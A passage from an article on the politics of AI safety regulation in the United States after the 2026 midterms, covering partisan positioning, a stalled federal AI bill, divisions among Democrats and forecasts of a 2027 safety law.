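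They also disagree about party politics. The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that candidates will all sound cautious about AI by the general election, so advocates should try to influence each party's nomination. It lists the objection that AI safety should stay non-partisan. The midterms made staying non-partisan harder. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, so a donor who wants results may now prefer Democrats. But advocates still need Republican votes. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60, and Trump would have to sign whatever passed.

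Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wants his fellow Republicans to compete for the issue. He wrote that they had lost ground on AI safety and could recover by 2028 if they turned Trump's agreement with AI companies into law (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). If other Republicans agree, AI risk may be less of a Democratic cause than the election results suggest.

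Prominence has already made one compromise harder. Before the midterms, Leicht supported a federal AI bill, GAAIA, because it would start building the government capacity that regulation needs. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats signalled strong opposition, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a victory before the election. Republican leaders in the House were sceptical too, so the bill might have failed even if AI had been an obscure subject. But parties have little reason to deny each other victories on subjects that voters ignore, and this is the sort of harm that people who urged caution about publicity had in mind.

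Democrats now have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford distinguish several groups in the party:

- Progressives around Sanders want moratoria on data centres, and taxes or other measures to protect workers.
- Business-friendly Democrats prefer to make developers share benefits with local communities, and would slow advanced AI down instead of banning it.
- Some want to begin with measures that are already popular, such as national disclosure rules like those of California and New York, or limits on addictive features aimed at children.
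- Others have taken up the safety groups' own demands, including independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports.

One party insider told them, "There is no plan." Newton fears a repeat of the effort to regulate social media, in which Congress spent about four years questioning executives and never agreed on what problem it was solving. The main result was a ban on TikTok that nobody enforced.

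Hashim is more optimistic. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first months of 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him towards the industry. Such a law would be a larger gain than anything the United States has adopted since the warnings began, but as of early December this is still a forecast.
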